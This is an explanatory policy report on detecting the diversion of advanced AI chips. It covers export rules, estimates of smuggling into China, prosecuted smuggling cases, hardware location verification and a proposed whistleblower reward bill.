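# Insider reporting and hardware-based verification for monitoring advanced AI chips

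## What has to be detected, and who is hiding it?

Advanced AI chips are the high-end processors that data centres use to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts where its companies' chips may go, and researchers have proposed international agreements that would also limit what states compute with them. Enforcing either kind of rule requires some way to find out who breaks it. One way is for somebody who learns of a violation through work or personal contact to tell an enforcer. Another is to use equipment, such as chips that show where they are or devices that record what the chips compute.

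### Why the rules attach to chips

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that a government trying to monitor powerful AI would find computing power easier to account for than electricity, algorithms or data. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up very little physical space. Frontier AI work needs thousands of specialised chips running for months, at a cost in the billions of dollars, which is hard to hide.

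Few companies make such chips. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia accounted for 67 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, Google for 18 percent and Amazon for 11 percent, according to figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index reproduced by the American Action Forum, a US policy institute. Manufacturing is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, produces Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the current rules on China.

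Chips are harder to control once they leave the factory. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, gives two reasons in an interview with Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. First, US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but the chips are made outside the United States, which makes it much harder for US law enforcement to notice when they are diverted or to intervene. Second, the designer often does not sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is a chance to divert it.

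Counting chips also doesn't cover small users. Baker and colleagues address only "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips used over multiple months. They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even if someone ran it on far fewer. They also expect violations to get easier as chips improve and become more numerous. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that the computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. A rule about chips can probably delay a given capability at the frontier but not hold it back forever.

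### A smuggler or a state

In export enforcement, the violator is a smuggler, a front company or a complicit employee, and a government is looking for them. The US enforcer is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, has traced routes into China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. BIS has the advantage that the Justice Department can prosecute people within its reach and that the main chip designers are American companies subject to American law.

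Those advantages mostly disappear inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is not illegal and vendors can look for customers fairly openly. But BIS does not need to stop all smuggling, and catching a ring after its fifth shipment is still useful. Feldgoise calls complete prevention impossible and describes the goal as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings to reduce future diversion, which means moving a chip to a place or user that its export licence or the law does not allow.

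In an international agreement, the violator may be a state with its own police, courts and networks. It can punish an engineer who talks, keep an inspector away from a building and tamper with the instruments in its data centres. It may also design its own chips, which would give the other side little reason to trust their security features. Baker and colleagues therefore argue that verification should work even against states determined to conceal what they are doing. A single undetected large cluster could be the whole violation. The agreements they have in mind are hypothetical, so the evidence for this setting is mostly analysis and analogy with arms control, whereas export enforcement has a record of real cases.

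The two settings can overlap. A government may tolerate private smugglers who supply its industry, and an outsider will struggle to tell whether it is also sponsoring them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring host governments to report breaches on their own territory. A host government is better placed than a foreign inspector to notice such a breach, so failing to report one counts as a sign of complicity.

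### What a violator could hide

Baker and colleagues take the terms "Prover" and "Verifier" from computer security. The Prover is the company or, under an international agreement, the government that must show it complies. The Verifier is the government body or third party that checks. The Prover confidentially declares which large clusters it owns and what it uses them for. Any chips, data centres or computing jobs it leaves out are undeclared compute.

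The Verifier then has four subgoals. The examples below are illustrations, apart from the one about biological data, which comes from the paper.

| Subgoal | What the Verifier must establish | What a violation would look like |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The Prover ran its declared jobs as described | False declaration: a lab reports a small training run that was in fact several times larger |
| 1.B | Those jobs, accurately described, comply with the rules | Open breach: a lab declares training data that contains prohibited biological sequences and hopes the Verifier overlooks it |
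| 2.A | Known data centres run no large undeclared jobs | Undeclared job: an operator reports half its chips as idle and trains a model on them |
| 2.B | No large clusters exist outside the declarations | Hidden data centre: a state fills a disused factory with several thousand chips. Diverted chips: a trading company orders servers for Malaysia and forwards them to China |

The scheme is logically complete, because if every declared large-scale use complies and there are no undeclared ones, then all large-scale use complies. A Prover that wants to cheat will pick the subgoal where it is least likely to get caught, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the lowest of the four. If a Verifier would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 20 percent of hidden data centres, its overall chance of catching a cheating Prover is about 20 percent. A Prover could also combine small violations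 in several places, each below the threshold, into a large one. Baker and colleagues propose a buffer against this, for instance setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the level that matters overall.

Export enforcement has mostly dealt with diverted chips, which fall under 2.B. Under a treaty, diversion would matter mainly as a way to supply a hidden data centre.

### People and devices

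Insider reporting is disclosure to an enforcer by someone who knows of a violation from work or personal contact. The insider might be a warehouse worker who sees servers repacked, or an engineer whose training run does not appear in the official log. BIS already uses tips from industry and voluntary self-disclosures, alongside trade and licensing data, intelligence and overseas checks on buyers. The disarmament literature describes a broader idea called societal verification, in which citizens and professional communities monitor a treaty alongside inspectors and instruments. People can in principle report any of the violations in the table, and a reporting programme needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal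 they are.

Hardware-based verification takes its evidence from the chip or from equipment near it. Its simplest form is location verification, which means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. The ping-based version times a chip's authenticated reply to a server at a known place, which limits how far away the chip can be. Other proposals monitor what the chip does. An on-device mechanism, meaning a function in the hardware or firmware, could log the jobs a chip runs and produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of the chip's identity or software. External devices could record network traffic or power use. A violator can feed these instruments false signals, which is called spoofing. Baker and colleagues sort verification options into six layers and judge that a determined state could probably get around the hardware-based ones until research makes substantial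 progress.

### The export rules in December 2026

The US has controlled exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. Whether a chip can now be exported there depends mainly on its computing speed and memory bandwidth. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, officials decide case by case on chips with a total processing performance (TPP, the regulation's measure of computing speed) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence for chips above those limits, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200.

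The case-by-case route requires the exporter to certify that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and that American orders will not be delayed. The buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, so chips made in Taiwan must first enter the country, where they incur a 25 percent tariff.

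US permission to sell AI chips to China has not led to steady sales. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the US government approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Around 600,000 H200s were also sitting in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

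A second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect two days after Kress's announcement. It closes a gap that let Chinese companies lawfully rent restricted chips in other countries, subject to some restrictions on end use. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total. That is at least about 570 chips of the class that BIS may license for China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender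 systems, like those of online shops, are exempt. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

Faisal (2026) reported on December 4, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip measures to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. One measure would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

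These rules affect what counts as evidence. An H200 in Shenzhen may be there lawfully, so an investigator needs the licence record as well as the location. A Blackwell chip in Shenzhen is still strong evidence of diversion. Under the November rule, a chip can be in Malaysia, where its owner says it is, and still be involved in a violation because of who rents it. A clerk who handles the customer contracts might catch that violation, but a location check would not.

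### How many chips smugglers have moved

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. She does not name the source, but the closest public estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), with a median of 466,000 chips. Because the smuggled chips vary in computing power, Epoch AI prefers to count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing power. Its median is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

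Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up for unnoticed cases. Second, it multiplied the number of Chinese grey-market vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by each vendor's annual sales, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gives 700,000.

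The two earlier estimates are by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who modelled 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, who extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI compares the three estimates as follows, with medians first and 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
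| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | – | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The medians are fairly close, but they support each other less than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its vendor model from CNAS. The underlying market data are also thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, and called these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

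Most of the uncertainty in the export-side estimate comes from not knowing what share of smuggling has been detected. Epoch AI assumes 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents by 80 percent gives about 350,000, and dividing by 10 percent gives 2.8 million, before any of the discounts. Indictments and press reports alone probably can't establish the detection rate, because they include only the cases that somebody found.

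Customs records provide a partial check on chip smuggling that does not depend on anyone getting caught. A later analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that one route, though customs figures can also differ for legitimate reasons, such as goods passing through a port on their way elsewhere.

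## How have smuggled chips been found so far?

Only two of the five large cases below have a publicly known starting point. The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip, and the case of Huawei's TSMC-made chips began when a research firm took a processor apart. Court papers from Operation Gatekeeper explain how US agents found one $30 million shipment, but not why they were already investigating the ring behind it.

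| Case | Quantity | Route | First known lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC chips in Huawei processors (October 2024) | More than 2 million dies | Taiwan to a Chinese chip designer, then Huawei | A teardown, then TSMC's report to the US government |
| Singapore servers (February 2025) | About $390 million | US suppliers to Singapore, then Malaysia; final destination unconfirmed | Anonymous tip |
| Operation Gatekeeper (December 2025) | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | US warehouses to China and Hong Kong, partly through Singapore and Malaysia | Unknown for the ring; a logistics company's representative for the main seizure |
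| Super Micro servers (March 2026) | $2.5 billion bought by a front company | United States to Taiwan, Southeast Asia and China | Undisclosed |
| Greg Lui (October 2026) | More than $300 million | United States to China through third countries | Unclear |

### An anonymous tip and a teardown

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that the American manufacturers Dell and Super Micro had supplied to companies there. Prosecutors allege that the men lied to the suppliers about who would end up with the servers. The following month, K. Shanmugam, then Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, said that an anonymous tip had prompted the investigation. He said the servers had gone on to Malaysia, but he did not yet know whether that was their final destination.

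The tipster could have been an employee, a competitor or somebody else, so the case is only suggestive evidence for insider reporting. But it shows that a tip can work outside the United States. Singapore could act on it without enforcing American export law, because lying to a supplier can be a crime there.

US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes apart electronics, opened a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Reuters reported at the time that TechInsights told TSMC, which notified the US Commerce Department. TSMC also stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

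A teardown produces physical evidence that is hard to dispute, but in this case it came late. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had them. A teardown would also help less with a smuggled Nvidia chip, because anyone who finds one in China can already tell who made it. An investigator needs to know who resold it.

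### Operation Gatekeeper

Gatekeeper has the most detailed public record of the five, because two BIS agents swore affidavits about it. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, helped by more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. US authorities seized over $50 million in chips and cash and charged two more men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong.

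The ring allegedly bought chips through straw purchasers, who told sellers the chips were for customers in the United States or places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Crews at American warehouses then replaced or covered the Nvidia labels with "SANDKYAN" labels, apparently an invented brand. Export filings described the chips as adapters.

BIS special agent Tyler Fox (2025) explains in the *Criminal Complaint* against Yuan how agents found the largest shipment. On May 10, 2025, they interviewed a representative of an American logistics company that stored freight for a Chinese one. The orders typically listed the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but, unusually, not their contents. The representative had watched visiting "engineers" open boxes marked Nvidia, and gave the agents photographs. Fourteen pallets were in a New Jersey warehouse, 26 more were on the way, and the engineers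 were due on May 12.

An undercover agent there that day saw two men changing the labels. One of them told him it was for "export purposes". Agents removed the goods on May 13. The owners thought the undercover agent had stolen them and offered him $1 million for their return if they could inspect the goods first. They sent six inspectors, at least four of them employees of Yuan's company in Virginia, and wired the money to an account the government had set up. The goods were worth about $30.3 million and included 91 boards with eight H200s each, or 728 chips.

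A second insider, an employee of Yuan's company, led agents to a smaller shipment. On May 28 the employee told them that Nvidia chips were being stored in the company's office, and sent photographs. Someone at the Shenzhen end of the ring then asked the employee to remove the Nvidia labels, and the employee did so and gave the labels to the agents. After the chips left on June 2, agents followed them to a New Jersey warehouse, where the chips had new labels calling them "contactor controllers" and paperwork for shipment to Germany. The shippers changed the destination to Taiwan after the agents' visit. BIS stopped the shipment on June 6 and found 85 A100s, worth about $663,000.

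Both insiders told agents where to find goods that were about to leave the country. Agents approached the employee first, and according to Fox the employee received neither money nor leniency. Fox does not say whether the agents or the logistics representative made first contact. Gatekeeper is therefore good evidence that insiders have useful information, but weak evidence that they will come forward without being asked.

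From March 12, the ring's New York shipping company filed export declarations for "adapters" with the classification field left blank, which Fox considers a sign of concealment. Agents searched these filings in May, seemingly after the warehouse visits, since Fox describes the search after them. If so, the warning signs had been in a government database for about two months. Many honest exporters presumably ship adapters too, so the search would have been much easier once agents had the company's name.

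More people knew about the relabelling than reported it. In the *Criminal Complaint* against Gong, BIS special agent Christopher O'Neill (2025) describes a group chat of 20 to 30 people used to organise the work. One worker had relabelled goods for Gong on four or five occasions. He had seen videos explaining that such chips could not go to China, and suspected that the job "was not a good thing". He had also entered the United States unlawfully, and talked to agents only after they arrested him for it. A worker in his position has information that would be useful to a tip line, but also has a strong reason to avoid the police, which the reward programme that some have proposed would have to overcome.

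### The Super Micro case

The largest case is one of the least informative about how it began. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from March 2026, names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of a US server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The manufacturer is Super Micro, which prosecutors have not charged.

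Liaw and Chang allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States, then went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and on to the buyer. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The widely quoted figure of about $2.5 billion covers everything the buyer bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. At $300,000 to $500,000 per eight-chip server, the full $2.5 billion would buy roughly 40,000 to 67,000 chips.

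Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, and they put shipments on hold and started audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

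The conspirators also staged thousands of non-working replica servers in the buyer's warehouses. Super Micro's auditors visited one of these warehouses in August 2025, and the conspirators reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moving them onto the replicas.

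The Justice Department did not disclose what first drew its attention to the scheme. There are several candidates:

- The compliance staff had concerns early on, but it is not public whether they took them to BIS. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters reported that Super Micro said it had cooperated with investigators, which does not settle who contacted whom.
- Hindenburg Research, an investment firm that bets against companies and publishes allegations about them, accused Super Micro of extensive sanctions evasion in 2024, as The Stack recalls. Super Micro denied it, and no public evidence connects the accusation to this investigation.
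- The camera footage is strong evidence against Sun, but probably wasn't the original lead. He was preparing for an inspection that the government had already decided to carry out.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, while Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). On December 8, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, the Chinese national Shuwei "Sam" Shao, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that the servers went to China partly on behalf of the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who was placing the orders. *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that one of those companies develops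 components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed before US law enforcement publicly linked Megaspeed to smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said Nvidia stopped because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. So a supplier can notice a problem when a customer refuses an inspection. But Huang also testified that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at its "customer's customer's customer".

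Some insiders may have been part of the problem. *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that a Taiwanese court had detained two Super Micro employees and an executive of another company, Albatron, in a related smuggling investigation. The following month, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents. They reportedly included a senior manager at Nvidia (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026). An employee who reported something odd to the wrong manager could have warned the smugglers, which is an argument for a reporting channel outside the company.

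The other large case of late 2026 involves Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. The FBI alleges that Lui sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government, and thanks partners in government and the private sector for their help. That help could have been anything from a seller's tip to an answer to a routine request for records.

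### How BIS normally gets leads

Besides industry tips, trade data and intelligence, BIS gets information from foreign governments and receives banks' reports of suspicious payments. Companies that disclose their own violations may receive a lower penalty. Since 2023, BIS has also given companies credit for reporting someone else's violation if they later face a penalty themselves. BIS can search export declarations, which Fox notes are mandatory for goods worth $2,500 or more and for anything that needs a licence. Agents also visit warehouses and freight companies. They found the 85 A100s in New Jersey during what BIS called "industry outreach".

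An end-use check is a visit to a foreign buyer or to the place where the goods are supposed to be. Before BIS grants a licence, an officer can check that the buyer is a real business with a plausible use for the product. After delivery, an officer can look for the goods and compare their serial numbers with the paperwork. This is called a post-shipment verification, and the December 2025 inspection in the Super Micro case was one.

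Few people are available to do these checks. In 2025 BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad, responsible for every kind of controlled product. CNAS noted that year that only one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes the main transshipment routes for AI chips. Agents based in the United States and embassy staff also carry out some checks. Officers need the host government's cooperation too, and in China the Ministry of Commerce has to arrange the visits. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to restrict trade with buyers whose government keeps blocking a check, which gives those buyers some reason to want the check to happen.

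More officers would help, but dummy servers can still fool officers who only count boxes and read stickers. Switching on a random sample of servers and reading the chips' identifiers electronically would be much harder to fake, though it takes longer and requires power and technical skill. Inspections can also come too late. The $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China in spring 2025, more than half a year before the Commerce Department's inspection, so even a perfect inspection could not have stopped them.

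### Trackers hidden in shipments

US authorities have also secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they considered at high risk of diversion to China, Reuters reported in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge. People in the server trade told Reuters they knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, usually hidden in the packaging. In one case from 2024, large trackers were on the outside of the boxes, and smaller ones were inside the packaging and the servers. American law enforcement has used the same technique for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts.

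These trackers are added to a shipment and are separate from the chips themselves. They can show investigators where the shipment goes and which warehouses it passes through, which can help build a case against people further along the route. But agents have to choose which shipment to track, so they usually use trackers to follow up a lead that came from another source.

Smugglers know about the trackers. Reuters' sources said that resellers regularly search shipments bound for China for them. In a separate prosecution in California, one alleged conspirator told another to look carefully for a tracker on a set of H200 servers. Repacking, as in the Super Micro case, would also leave behind any tracker that was only in the original box. That tracker might still reveal where the repacking happened, which could be enough to find the people responsible.

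No public account of the five cases above reports that a hidden tracker provided the first lead. This is weak evidence about how useful trackers are, because investigators have good reason not to disclose that they use them.

### What the detected cases can show

Prosecutors must present evidence of a crime, but they can often do so without revealing what prompted the investigation. Fox states that his affidavit leaves out some of what he knows, which is normal for a document meant only to establish probable cause. Naming a tipster could expose that person to retaliation and discourage others from coming forward, and intelligence agencies protect their sources for similar reasons. Tips and intelligence may therefore have started more of these cases than the public record shows, so we can't determine each method's share by counting the known leads.

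The cases are also a skewed sample of smuggling, because American prosecutors mostly find schemes with people, warehouses or bank accounts they can reach. All four defendants in the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* lived in the United States. In the department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the defendants allegedly sought chips from a California company to send to China through Thailand. A ring that buys servers in Malaysia from a Malaysian reseller may never deal with anyone who would think to call BIS.

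This effect can be large. Suppose 100 smuggling rings operate partly in the United States and 100 operate entirely abroad, and investigators catch 30 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second. Of the 32 rings caught, 30 would have an American connection. Someone who looked only at those cases would conclude that nearly all smuggling rings operate partly in the United States, when only half do.

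For the same reason, the cases cannot show how many smuggling rings have escaped detection, and a run of new indictments could equally result from more smuggling, more BIS agents, or one arrested broker naming the others.

Individual cases are more useful for learning how a method works or fails. Gatekeeper shows that one person in a warehouse can lead agents to a shipment within days, and the Super Micro case shows that a seller's audits can fail if senior employees take part in the scheme, as they allegedly did. The cases reveal much less about chips that report their own location. No law required the chips in these shipments to do so, as the Chip Security Act would, so the lack of leads from location reports doesn't suggest that the technology would fail.

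## How would paying for tips about smuggled chips work?

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations a share of the resulting fine. The US Senate passed it on May 20, 2026, but it is not yet law. Its sponsors modelled it on a programme that Congress created in 2010 at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets.

### From a tip to a payment

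Under the US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, individuals could report violations alone or together, whether or not they are US citizens, but companies could not. The bill also excludes federal employees who report violations as part of their jobs, and people on three US government blacklists. BIS would have 120 days to set up the programme and a secure website for reports.

To earn an award, a tipster must volunteer "original information" before any government official asks for it. The information must come from the tipster's own knowledge or analysis, and BIS must not already have it from another source. It can't come only from news reports or official proceedings, unless the tipster was the source for them.

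An engineer who took apart a processor and recognised an illegal supplier could qualify, because analysis counts, and so could a warehouse worker who saw someone changing labels. Under the bill's last condition, the employee who led agents to the smaller shipment in Operation Gatekeeper would probably get nothing, because the agents approached the employee first.

BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. It would have to update the tipster at least every 90 days, though it could withhold even the existence of an investigation. As first introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) required updates every 30 days and gave BIS 180 days to finish all but the most complex investigations. The version that passed requires only that BIS finish them in "a reasonable amount of time".

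If a tip leads to a fine, the Commerce Department may pay the tipster 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects. The share depends on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. People who report jointly split the award equally.

The Senate bill sets no minimum fine for an award, but it lets the department decide whether to pay one, and the 10 percent floor applies only if it does. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as introduced in November 2025, makes the award mandatory when the fine exceeds $1 million, as the SEC programme does. A tipster would therefore be better off under the House bill in a large case and under the Senate bill in a small one.

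The Senate bill also might pay nothing for a tip that led only to a seizure. It lists forfeiture, in which the government permanently takes property connected to a crime, as one of the outcomes the programme should reward, but its formula for awards counts only fines. Smuggling cases often involve seizures, as Gatekeeper did.

### Anonymity and retaliation

A tipster can report anonymously, for instance through a lawyer, but may have to tell BIS who they are in order to get paid. They must also submit the information under penalty of perjury to qualify for an award.

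The Commerce Department would have to keep the tipster's identity confidential, and nobody could obtain it through a public-records request. But the government might have to reveal it to a defendant in a public proceeding. The department could also share it with other agencies, including foreign police, if they gave assurances of confidentiality that the department considered appropriate. That might worry a clerk whose employer, say a Malaysian reseller, has good connections to the local police.

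Employers could not fire, demote, threaten or harass someone for reporting. A worker who suffered retaliation could sue in federal court for reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. Someone who knowingly made a false report would lose this protection.

People who tell only their boss may not be protected from retaliation either. The Senate bill protects reports to an employer, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Department. Because of a similar definition, the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the SEC programme's protection did not cover an employee who had reported only internally. The House bill avoids this problem by explicitly protecting internal reports. It also forbids employers to impede contact with the department.

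Neither version mentions employers abroad. American courts usually presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, so the clerk in Malaysia probably couldn't use these protections.

### The fund

Awards would come from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund at the Treasury. The fund would also pay for reviewing reports, training staff and running the website. Once BIS had paid all outstanding awards, it could spend the remainder on other export enforcement. Under the Senate bill, money left at the end of the year would go back to the Treasury, except the estimated amount still owed in awards. The House bill would let the fund keep at least $100 million.

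Supporters expect the programme to pay for itself. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in its *Issue Brief* that the fund could grow within a year or two because BIS already brings in penalties fairly steadily. The median annual total since fiscal year 2011 is $29 million, including criminal penalties.

I don't think this works under the Senate text.

The fund would receive fines only from cases that began with a tip or depend on one, so most of the penalties BIS already collects wouldn't go into it. BIS would have to launch the programme from its ordinary budget, because the fund would be empty until the first tips had led to fines.

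### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the House bill by 43 votes to 1 on April 22, 2026, according to *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* on the tracking site wtfvote.us. The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent four weeks later. The House received the Senate bill on May 21 and held it at the desk, meaning it did not refer the bill to a committee. The legislative tracker Congress Docket lists no action after that.

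Faisal lists three chip measures as part of the deal on the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The whistleblower bill is not among them, so the House would have to pass it separately or attach it to other legislation before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Otherwise, the sponsors would have to start again in the next Congress.

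### What a tip could be worth

*A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) explains that BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction. A company that diverted $100 million worth of AI servers to China could therefore be fined up to $200 million. A diversion of that size is realistic. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. Grunewald works at the think tank IAPS, so his article and the IAPS brief are not independent assessments.

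The award is then:

award = fine × share of the fine collected × award rate

If BIS collects the maximum fine of $200 million, an award of 10 to 30 percent would be $20 million to $60 million.

Actual fines can be much lower than the maximum. In 2023, the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million over five years for about $1.1 billion in sales to Huawei. The fine was 27 percent of the value of the goods. At that rate, a $100 million diversion would bring a fine of $27 million and an award of $2.7 million to $8.1 million.

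Now suppose the violator is a small reseller in Malaysia, and BIS can collect only the $500,000 it holds in an American bank account. BIS could still impose a $200 million fine, but the award would be at most $150,000. If BIS couldn't reach any of the reseller's assets, the award would be zero.

| Outcome of a $100 million diversion | Fine | Collected | Award (10–30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, paid in full | $200 million | $200 million | $20–60 million |
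| Fine at the Seagate rate, paid in full | $27 million | $27 million | $2.7–8.1 million |
| Maximum fine, $500,000 within reach | $200 million | $500,000 | $50,000–150,000 |
| Maximum fine, nothing within reach | $200 million | $0 | $0 |

A tip may also lead nowhere. If a potential tipster puts the chance of success at 5 percent, the expected award is $1 million to $3 million in the first row but only $2,500 to $7,500 in the third, an amount few people would risk their job for.

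The tip would be worth more if it implicated a richer company further up the supply chain, such as the manufacturer that sold the servers. But Grunewald notes that BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine a company without evidence that it knew of the violation, and smugglers usually lie to their suppliers. In many cases, the richer company may not have done anything that BIS would penalise.

The case of Huawei's TSMC-made chips may be an exception, because TSMC is a large company with a lot to lose in the United States. Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion. IAPS calculates that whoever discovered the violation could have received $300 million, assuming the highest award rate and full payment.

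### The SEC's record

The SEC programme had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025, according to Grunewald. Since it pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties, he infers that their tips contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. IAPS gives a more cautious figure of over $6 billion. Some of those penalties would presumably have been imposed without the tips, so neither figure measures how much the programme added.

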